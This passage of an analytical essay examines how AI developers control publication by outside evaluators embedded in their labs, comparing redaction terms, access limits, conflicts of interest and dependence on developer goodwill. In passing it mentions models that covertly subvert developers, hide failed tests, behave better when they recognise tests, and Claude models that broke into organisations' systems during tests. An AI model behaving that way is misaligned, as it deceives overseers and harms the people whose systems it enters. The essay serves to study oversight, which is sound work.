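METR nevertheless supports such evaluations as a way to work out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. This is a good argument for an experiment, but it weakens the longer the experiment lasts. In November 2025 METR called the arrangement a "pilot". In June 2026 it used almost the same footnote but replaced "pilot" with "evaluation", and OpenAI still had its veto. That autumn OpenAI signaled that it might rely on redaction instead.

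### What other companies and testers promise

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has not set a common rule on publication. In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), it calls for assessors to sign confidentiality agreements, receive only the minimum information they need, report their results comprehensively and be open about limitations. The Forum gives assessors no right to publish and does not address what should happen if a developer objects to an assessor's report. It lists protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercial information as future work.

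The Frontier Model Forum asks assessors to be independent in judgment and method, bringing their own tests and challenging a developer's assumptions. An assessor who did both but reported the results only to the developer would still count as independent in this sense. The Forum presents its report as a description of its members' emerging practices, which often differ, and not as a set of standards.

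The Frontier Model Forum has been more specific about biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three groups. Developers can publish high-level findings, public benchmark results and a study's limitations. They should share detailed methods and analysis only within trusted networks, and a model's specific weaknesses only in private. For many of these items, including high-level findings, the right group can depend on the evaluation's result.

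That exception makes sense for biological weapons, where an alarming result could tell an attacker which model to use. It would be a bad rule for tests of whether a model deceives its developers. Few attackers could use the fact that a model lies about its mistakes, and the model's users most need to know it. If developers copied the exception into general testing contracts, they would have a respectable reason to publish good results and keep bad ones private.

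Companies' own accounts of their terms are hard to compare. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, gave the most generous answer in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. It said evaluators could publish without approval after release, and that it had committed to reproducing an independently written report without redactions. But it also selected arrangements that allow company review and redaction, and it preferred not to identify the organizations it intended to share its model with, so outsiders cannot ask them whether it keeps its promise. xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing before release, so it had no terms to describe.

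OpenAI gave a more informative answer and described more restrictive terms. It requires testers to get approval before publishing pre-release results, and it said it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. It sometimes publishes its own summary of a tester's findings after showing it to the tester. A tester who disliked the summary could object, but would need approval to correct it publicly using pre-release results.

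Testers also set their own limits on publication. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organization to refusing work that would misrepresent its results. Apollo also keeps every new project at its highest level of secrecy until someone makes a case for sharing more, and removes sensitive information from its publications, so an omission from an Apollo report is not necessarily the developer's doing. Refusing to misrepresent results protects Apollo's credibility, but if a developer insisted on a misleading edit, Apollo's remedy would be to publish nothing, which a developer with something to hide might accept.

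Readers could judge such cases better if every report explained the restrictions on it. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that reports state who the evaluators were, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. METR's notes already include much of this information, but those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol don't list the cuts, as Sato did for GPT-5. Such a list could describe each cut in general terms, as his did, without revealing secrets.

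## Redaction rights and evaluators working inside the lab

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the test scores in it came from a model that anyone could soon use. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, learns from logs, code, training records and conversations, most of which the public will never see. If a developer can block every conclusion that depends on non-public information, it can block almost everything an embedded evaluator has to report.

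Developers invite outside evaluators in partly because they want people to believe the findings, and hardly anyone would trust a report whose conclusions the developer controlled. But no company will give outsiders access to its internal systems and let them publish whatever they find. Usually, the evaluator decides what to conclude and the developer may remove particular passages. The two sides then argue less about whether the report comes out than about what the developer can cut, on what grounds, and whether the evaluator can disclose the cuts.

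Companies did not offer this compromise at first. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

### Why it matters that evaluators can mention a cut

Suppose an evaluator publishes ten reports on a developer, and the developer makes an important cut in three of them. If the evaluator can say so, readers know which three to treat with caution and can take the other seven as complete. If it can't, a reader who suspects that cuts happen must be equally wary of all ten. A developer with mostly good results can therefore benefit from letting evaluators report redactions. The right also discourages petty cuts, because disclosing them draws attention.

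Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency", and evaluators can have it to different degrees. A sentence such as "the developer removed some confidential information" could refer to a project's codename or to the main evidence. Readers learn much more if the evaluator can describe the kind of information missing and how the gap affects its conclusions. The strongest version also lets the evaluator say it thinks the cut was unjustified.

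### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had some experience with redactions before its staff worked inside a lab. Anthropic writes risk reports, in which it argues that particular dangers from its models are low, and METR publishes separate reviews of those arguments. METR lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials, and the review discusses both Anthropic's argument and the redactions for the public version. People who have only the public version can therefore get an opinion on the redactions from a reviewer who has seen the missing text. This makes it risky for a company to use redactions to hide bad news, as long as the reviewer is free to object.

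METR also left a record of how the documents changed, in more detail than outsiders usually see. It reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March 2026 and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between the versions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update its public report to resemble the March version, and promised a new review if other changes materially affected its opinions. It followed the same procedure in May for the section on AI that automates research in another Anthropic report.

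A weakness of this kind of review is that Anthropic still writes the main report, so it can leave out a fact without a redaction that a reviewer could point to. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that it knew of non-public evidence that was not in Anthropic's report, and that it had not reviewed whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. METR may have had good reasons for not reviewing this, since some of the evidence had come to it through other projects. Still, a right to comment on redactions does little good if the reviewer does not also look at omissions.

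### Approving facts instead of a report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies chose which non-public information METR could disclose, but METR wrote the main text of the public report itself. It sent them a draft as a courtesy, not for approval.

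Under this arrangement, a company could withhold facts but could not rewrite METR's judgment, whereas a company that approves a single document could control both. Suppose METR knows six reassuring facts about a company and four worrying ones, and the company releases only the six. METR cannot publish the other four, but it doesn't have to write the favorable conclusion that the six alone would support.

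The schedule also helped, because METR designed the exercise to assess companies at regular intervals instead of at each product launch, when an evaluator has little time to argue over a passage. A periodic report also covers models that the company uses internally and may never release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

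### Sixty-one pages and a summary

OpenAI had much more control over a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at its offices from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The pilot overlapped with their separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each organization sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

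OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some of their earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. When they published the summary on 22 October, they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

There is a decent case for most of these terms. Details of a monitoring system's weaknesses are among the most dangerous things an evaluator could publish, and OpenAI was still expanding the system. The pilot was also partly an experiment in how to give outsiders this much access. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

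None of this justifies the ban on disclosing redactions. Telling readers that OpenAI had removed two passages about the system's coverage would not help anyone evade the system. METR and Redwood disclosed the ban itself, so readers at least know that the summary may have unmarked redactions. But they cannot tell whether it has any, or how much the 61 pages differ in tone from the summary.

### METR at Anthropic

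On 14 October 2026 METR published its own proposal for how developers should work with outside assessors. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR much of what it had asked for.

METR's embedded staff have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can redact the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. The categories it may redact include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publicly describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information.

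The categories matter because they depend on what a passage is about, not on how it makes Anthropic look. An employee's legal email is privileged whether it is flattering or damning. Anthropic could still stretch a category, for example by treating any description of how a model reasons as architecture. But METR could object in public, and readers could judge for themselves whether the description sounded like architecture.

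Reuters reports that METR is also denied access to the same three kinds of information. If the limits work, METR's published reports will seldom need redactions in those categories. The more important restriction therefore comes earlier, when Anthropic decides what METR can see. An evaluator that never learned an architectural detail can report that architecture was off limits, but not how the detail affected its conclusions.

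Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is reasonable as a description of access, but it is misleading about publication. Bank inspectors generally keep their findings on individual banks confidential, and they work for the state, which can order a bank to change. METR cannot order Anthropic to change, so publication is the main way it can put pressure on the company.

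Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may matter as much as the redaction clause.

### OpenAI's principles of September 2026

OpenAI set out its own approach in September, after Sam Altman had promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. It said that outside organizations would assess its models during training, internal use and after release, sometimes for weeks or months. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists four subjects for the assessments:

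- safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use
- the most important safeguards
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks
- serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions

OpenAI also listed principles for a good evaluation. The company and the evaluator should agree on clearly defined questions. Access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Standards and methods should be transparent. Evaluators should be competent and independent, and they should publish responsibly, protecting sensitive and confidential information.

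The publication principle is vague where disputes are most likely, because "sensitive" can cover more than "confidential". Google's review of sensitive topics, for example, covered some subjects that were awkward for the company but not secret. If the developer alone decides what is sensitive, the principle could let it remove material to protect its reputation. The requirement to agree on the questions also gives OpenAI influence over a report before anyone writes it.

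Responsible publication normally includes giving the company time to fix a dangerous weakness before it is made public. Security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they may publish even if the company hasn't finished. Without one, a company that can delay a report until it has fixed the problem may be tempted to work slowly. In the METR and Redwood pilot, 72 days passed between the end of the work and the public summary. By then, OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. Nobody has said that the repairs were the reason for the wait.

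A grace period works well for a weakness that engineers can patch, but much less well for a finding that a model conceals its misconduct, because there may be no patch and retraining could take months without solving the problem.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Transluce plans to use it in its final report to describe the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

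A shared standard makes it harder to hide a restriction by not mentioning it. If every evaluator reported against the same list, a reader could compare an assessment at OpenAI with one at Anthropic and notice, for example, that only one evaluator could speak to staff in private. But Transluce has promised only to document its conditions, not to turn down work that falls short of the standard. AEF-1 would restrain developers more if evaluators were willing to refuse such work, though a developer may respond to a small nonprofit's refusal by inviting another evaluator.

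### Four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal, and the public knows most about those with Apollo Research and Transluce.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. The team will study subversion, a model's covert attempts to work against its developers' intentions. It will examine whether training encouraged subversion, whether tough tests bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo plans two public reports, each listing the questions it could not assess.

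OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavorable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

The word "simply" leaves room for mixed motives. Most unfavorable evidence from inside a lab is also confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality to justify a cut it wanted for an improper reason. Apollo is better placed than outsiders to notice this because it also sees the favorable evidence. If OpenAI let Apollo publish the success rate from one table but removed the failure rate from the next, Apollo could explain that the failure rate revealed no more about the model than the success rate did. Even if Apollo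 could not publish the failure rate, readers would understand why it was missing.

Apollo's rule on conversations with staff is stricter, since it requires either independent proof or OpenAI's attestation, a formal statement confirming what the employee said. There are sensible reasons for this. An engineer may misremember, exaggerate, or describe a plan that the company dropped. Staff would also stop making casual remarks to an evaluator that printed them.

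But the rule returns the decision to OpenAI whenever Apollo can't access the records. Suppose an engineer mentions that a training run last spring rewarded a model for hiding failed tests. If last spring falls outside the agreed period, Apollo can't check the logs and must ask OpenAI to attest to the remark. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

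A refusal means more when refusals are rare. If OpenAI attests to 18 of 20 statements, readers will want to know about the other two. If it routinely refuses 15 of 20, no single refusal means much. Apollo could help readers by publishing the totals, if the agreement allows it.

Asking for an attestation may also expose the employee who spoke to Apollo. Apollo is allowed to talk only to staff OpenAI has authorized, and must send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company. If only three authorized engineers know about a training run, OpenAI can easily guess which one mentioned it. After the October dismissals, an engineer might well decide not to mention it.

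#### Transluce

Transluce has a shorter pilot, which runs for six weeks from early December. Its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses after training to look for behavior such as deception. They will have access to a few models, selected tests, many transcripts and the company's safety cases. OpenAI must approve each person and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

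Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce has promised to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Reporting only redactions would leave out the declined requests, because redactions apply to material the evaluator has already seen and written about.

OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a phrase that could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce's announcement also doesn't include a protection like Apollo's for unfavorable findings. Transluce controls the rest of the text, and it can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

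The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, which leaves the evaluator no particular passages to argue over. A developer that redacts a report has to choose what to cut and can expect the evaluator to mention it. The ban removes good and bad results alike, so it is not reputational filtering in the strict sense. But the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the danger from models that companies use before releasing them, and Transluce can't tell the public anything specific about that danger.

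Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and, if that fails, directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is the only formal appeal in any of the agreements whose details are public, and it could be valuable if the committee is willing to overrule the company.

#### METR and Goodfire

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments within that run. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. There was only a preliminary agreement for METR to also assess OpenAI's monitoring.

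Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's staff, though it will also publish findings as the work goes on. This looks like contract work for OpenAI to Mowshowitz, and the comparison seems fair. Such work can make models safer, but the public should not count it as an outside check.

The table compares the four embedded arrangements whose publication terms are best known.

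| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff OpenAI selects | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
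| Who redacts | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Grounds for redaction | Sensitive information | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged material and architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | No | Yes, and dispute them | Yes, and explain their effect | Yes, if they meaningfully affect its conclusions |
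| Other limits on publication | Broad summary only | None reported | No staff remarks without attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | None reported | Public objection | None reported | OpenAI's executives, then the board committee |

### The critics and the replies

Most critics of the November agreements start from Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She also complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, and compared the assessors to an employee who may discuss work only with approved colleagues.

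Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired in October, argued that the program treats assessors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reported his comment, but it is a weak source that mostly repeats NPR's report. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood, so he knows better than most what an outside team needs.

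Mowshowitz is more generous. He welcomes the agreements, since he thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them, and he considers the four organizations good choices. But he thinks the agreements plainly fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that it and other companies signed in September, and did not mention the promise. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from it.

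OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

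The lack of standards is a reasonable excuse for starting small, but less so for OpenAI's particular restrictions, because Anthropic had announced much more generous terms a month earlier. OpenAI could fairly reply that Anthropic gave those terms to one organization, while OpenAI took in four at once, and that Anthropic also limits its less established evaluators.

The evaluators have not oversold the arrangements. Transluce states in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step and plans a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. It also warns that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency. This candor counts in favor of the evaluators, and somewhat in favor of OpenAI, which let them publish the terms.

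The critics talk mainly about access, but limits on access also affect publication. Internal messages are one of the best places to independently confirm what an employee has said. Without them, Apollo will need attestations more often, and OpenAI will more often decide what Apollo can publish.

### When the conclusion is public and the evidence is not

Redaction is hardest to accept when the developer lets an evaluator publish an alarming conclusion but removes the evidence for it. Infobae notes that OpenAI's control over Apollo's supporting evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

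Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's training rewarded a model for hiding its failures. OpenAI redacts the training records and transcripts Apollo relied on, and Apollo discloses the redaction. If OpenAI then replies that Apollo misread the records, readers cannot check who is right without seeing the documents.

A reader can still learn something, but how much depends on how often the evaluator raises false alarms. Suppose the reader initially put the chance of this training fault at 20% and believes Apollo would detect a real fault 90% of the time. If Apollo would wrongly report a fault in 10% of sound training runs, its conclusion raises the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If it would do so in 30% of them, the probability rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. Without the transcripts, outside experts can't look for the mistake themselves, so they have to guess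 the false-alarm rate from the evaluator's reputation, and embedded evaluation is too new for anyone to have much of a record.

A reassuring conclusion published without evidence also depends on the evaluator's reliability, and the developer has no reason to dispute it. METR's upper limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was based partly on undisclosed information that made METR more confident, which the public cannot check. Unsupported reassurance may be more dangerous than unsupported alarm, because readers are more likely to question an alarming report.

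A conclusion can have an effect even when some of the evidence for it is withheld, and METR's November review of Anthropic, which left out confidential findings, may be an example. That month, Boise State Public Radio reported that a recent report about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development had raised concern in the field. If this was METR's review, as seems likely, other researchers took its conclusion seriously despite the gaps. Anthropic's acceptance of the review probably helped, since readers would have had much less to go on if the company had publicly disputed it.

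Developers could often redact less. The number of runs, the rate of misconduct and a description of the method would usually let experts judge whether a conclusion was plausible, and would be of little use to a competitor. In the case of the hidden failures, Apollo might publish that it found the reward in 40 of 500 sampled tasks and describe how it chose the sample, while OpenAI kept the tasks confidential. This approach fails only when the secret information is itself the evidence, as when a model's architecture makes it hard to monitor.

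In that case, a second evaluator could read the same records and say whether it agreed. OpenAI now has four outside organizations in its offices, but it has given each a different task and different access, so they cannot easily check one another. The board committee will see Transluce's full findings and could say whether a redaction was fair, though skeptics may not trust a committee of OpenAI's own foundation.

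The developer's right of reply is also a problem, because a company can remove evidence from a report and then claim that the evaluator misread that evidence, which readers cannot see. Anthropic's agreement helps a little, because METR can say that a redaction was unjustified. A fairer rule would require a developer that disputes a conclusion to either release the evidence or show it to a second evaluator whom both sides accept. No agreement announced by November 2026 is known to include such a rule.

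## Dependence on the developer for access and money

An evaluator whose contract lets it publish freely may still hold back because it wants the developer to invite it again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The argument behind this worry has five steps:

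1. Evaluators need future access to a developer's unreleased models and internal records.
2. The developer decides who gets that access.
3. An unfavorable report makes the developer less likely to grant it.
4. Evaluators know this.
5. They therefore soften their reports, even where no clause requires it.

There is good evidence that evaluators need access and that developers control it. The evidence that developers punish criticism is much weaker, and most of what outsiders know about evaluators softening their criticism comes from the evaluators themselves.

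### Needing another invitation

Nine of METR's twelve partnership evaluations covered OpenAI models and five covered Anthropic models, including two that covered both. METR has therefore depended on the same two companies since March 2023, and would lose much of its pre-release work if either stopped cooperating.

Evaluators' need for access is probably growing. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, outside evaluators and governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. One reason is that models increasingly recognize tests and may behave better during them. The developer's own logs are the easiest place to see how a model behaves when it does not expect a test.

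An evaluator can reduce its dependence by studying public models, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen, or by working with several developers. But studying public models shows little about how developers use models internally, and working with several developers may become harder. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October 2026 would have stopped evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks between competitors less likely, but it would also give evaluators more to lose by offending their only host.

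### The developer's choice of evaluators

The White House Accord of September 2026 put some pressure on its signatories to invite an outside evaluator, but did not specify which one or how the review should work. In many cases, OpenAI also controls who is on a visiting team by approving each member. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

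SecureBio, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing for Astra before its release, although the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another safety organization, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

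The developer's power to choose evaluators can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators could study a model's tendency to hide mistakes. Because their methods and standards differ, six would find it acceptable and four would not. A developer that knows their habits can invite three of the six. The public would then read three sincere, favorable reports and none from the four critics. This distortion does not require the last three steps of the argument, because nobody has to be punished or afraid.

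There is little sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has chosen lenient evaluators so far. METR had publicly embarrassed both companies before they invited its staff inside. But a developer can choose different evaluators for its next model, perhaps without explaining why.

### Whether criticism costs access

The best-known tester to lose access is Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host who tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022. In November 2023, he said on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, that he had become worried that OpenAI's safety measures were too weak, discussed this with a few people he trusted, and taken his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. By his account, he then learned that the company considered him indiscreet, and it removed him from the testing program.

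Labenz's removal shows that a developer can end a tester's access quickly and without any public process. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI punishes criticism, because he had discussed a confidential model with outsiders, which a company could treat as a breach whatever he had said about it. He had also published nothing by then, so OpenAI was not reacting to an unfavorable report.

Evaluators do not always lose access after criticizing a developer or reporting unfavorable findings. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic still gave METR staff broad internal access months later. OpenAI also kept inviting METR after METR reported embarrassing behavior by OpenAI's models.

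Apollo Research tested OpenAI's tolerance more directly in December 2026, early in its four-month pilot at the company, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo's evaluators the promised access. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the talks, but that Apollo could ask for more access.

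Meinke's complaint is good evidence that dependence does not completely keep evaluators from speaking out. However, he was criticizing the terms of the work, and Apollo had a strong reason to do so early. Researchers at Nightingale, the safety group that had already criticized OpenAI's terms, expected Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If it does, it will look better for having complained beforehand. Chen's irritated reply shows that public criticism has some downside, though it is not evidence that OpenAI will exclude Apollo from future work.

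These cases are a biased sample, because losing access is rarely as visible as it was for Labenz. A developer that wants to avoid a critic can choose not to invite them back and say that it needed different expertise. To detect this, outsiders would need to know which evaluators each developer considered and why it rejected some of them.

### What evaluators say about their own caution

METR has acknowledged this incentive. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it said that working with non-public models and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An organization can recognize an incentive and still resist it, so the disclosure is better evidence that the incentive exists than that METR yields to it.

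The best evidence of actual softening comes from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that the two organizations edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and stood by their findings. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

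METR had said that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5 report changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. The tone of the Hugging Face report did change. Some of the edits may have made the report fairer or clearer, but readers can't tell which ones because they have not seen the earlier draft.

METR and Redwood said they worried about whether developers would invite any outsiders after future incidents, which is a more public-spirited reason than protecting their own invitations. Dependence on developers could therefore lead even an evaluator that did not care about its own future to soften a report, in order to preserve access for others. This reasoning has some merit, because a harsh report that ended outside investigations could leave the public knowing less. But it can justify softening any report, and the incentive is strongest after the most serious incidents.

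### Payment and other ties

METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. This money protects METR against a developer cutting off its income, but not much against one cutting off its access, because donations cannot buy an unwilling company's internal logs.

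Testing the strongest models over long tasks is expensive, so an evaluator that received free tokens from a developer would have to replace that subsidy if the relationship ended. Donors could cover the cost for a larger organization like METR, but a small one might have to drop the work.

Accenture has much closer ties to Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly, which it said was because the work is important and urgent. The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large companies adopt Claude, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. Accenture therefore benefits if customers trust the product whose safety Faculty assesses.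 NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this potential conflict of interest.

Accenture's size could make it more independent than a small nonprofit, because losing a fee from Anthropic would matter less to it. But Accenture also sells Claude services, and this is probably a more important link to Anthropic than the fee. A damaging report by Faculty, its subsidiary, could hurt those sales. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

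*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the best-known precedent in financial auditing, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world, so having many other clients did not protect it.

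According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. This rule would exclude Accenture from evaluating Anthropic. It would probably exclude Deloitte and PwC, two of the largest auditing firms, because Anthropic also lists them as partners that help businesses use Claude.

The prospect of an acquisition can create a conflict of interest even if no sale happens. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good otherwise. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but the founders of a company that a developer might buy have more to gain from pleasing that developer than the staff of a nonprofit do.

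Personal ties are harder to avoid in a field of a few dozen organizations. METR disclosed that it worked from a research center that also hosts some lab employees, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Evaluators also hire from the labs. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former lab employees may own shares they cannot sell for some time, which gives them a financial interest in the company they are judging. An evaluator may also hope to work at a lab.

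Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving from labs to auditors and from auditors to labs. A waiting period before joining a lab seems more useful for publication, because it weakens the incentive to impress a future employer. A waiting period for people leaving labs would exclude some of the best-qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Requiring new evaluators to sell their shares, or keeping them off projects about their former employer, might deal with much of the conflict of interest while excluding fewer qualified people.

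### Epoch AI and Irregular

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and announced it in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. In December OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had scored more than 25%, far above any earlier model, and Epoch acknowledged the funding in a revised version of its paper.

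The omission became a public controversy in January 2025. According to Windows Central's *We made a mistake in not being more transparent*, some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed nondisclosure agreements without knowing who was paying. OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch kept a set of problems OpenAI had not seen so it could check the company's results.

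Besiroglu also wrote on the forum LessWrong that Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had restricted it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch therefore stayed silent mostly because of a contract, and the case does not show an evaluator censoring itself. But Epoch accepted that contract while it depended on OpenAI's money, and the restriction hid a conflict of interest from the people best placed to object to it.

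Despite OpenAI's funding, Epoch published a lower score for o3 than OpenAI had. Its April 2025 test of the released version gave about 10%, though the model version and the set of problems differed from those in OpenAI's test. Readers could make sense of the discrepancy partly because they now knew about the funding.

Irregular, the security firm that helped run the tests in which Claude models broke into three organizations' systems, is a less clear case. The public learned of the intrusions from Anthropic and the press, not from Irregular, months after the first one.

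Irregular may not have known of the intrusions until Anthropic told it, so it would be unfair to treat its silence as softening. Still, the case shows that an outside firm's involvement does little to guarantee that the public will learn of an incident. The firm might not notice the incident, and if it did, it would normally report to the developer first, as its client. The public would hear only if the client or the contract allowed it.

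### Evidence from drug and device studies

Nobody has measured how dependence on developers affects AI evaluations. Medicine has the closest large body of evidence, because companies have long sponsored studies of their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The table gives its main results. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies than in others.

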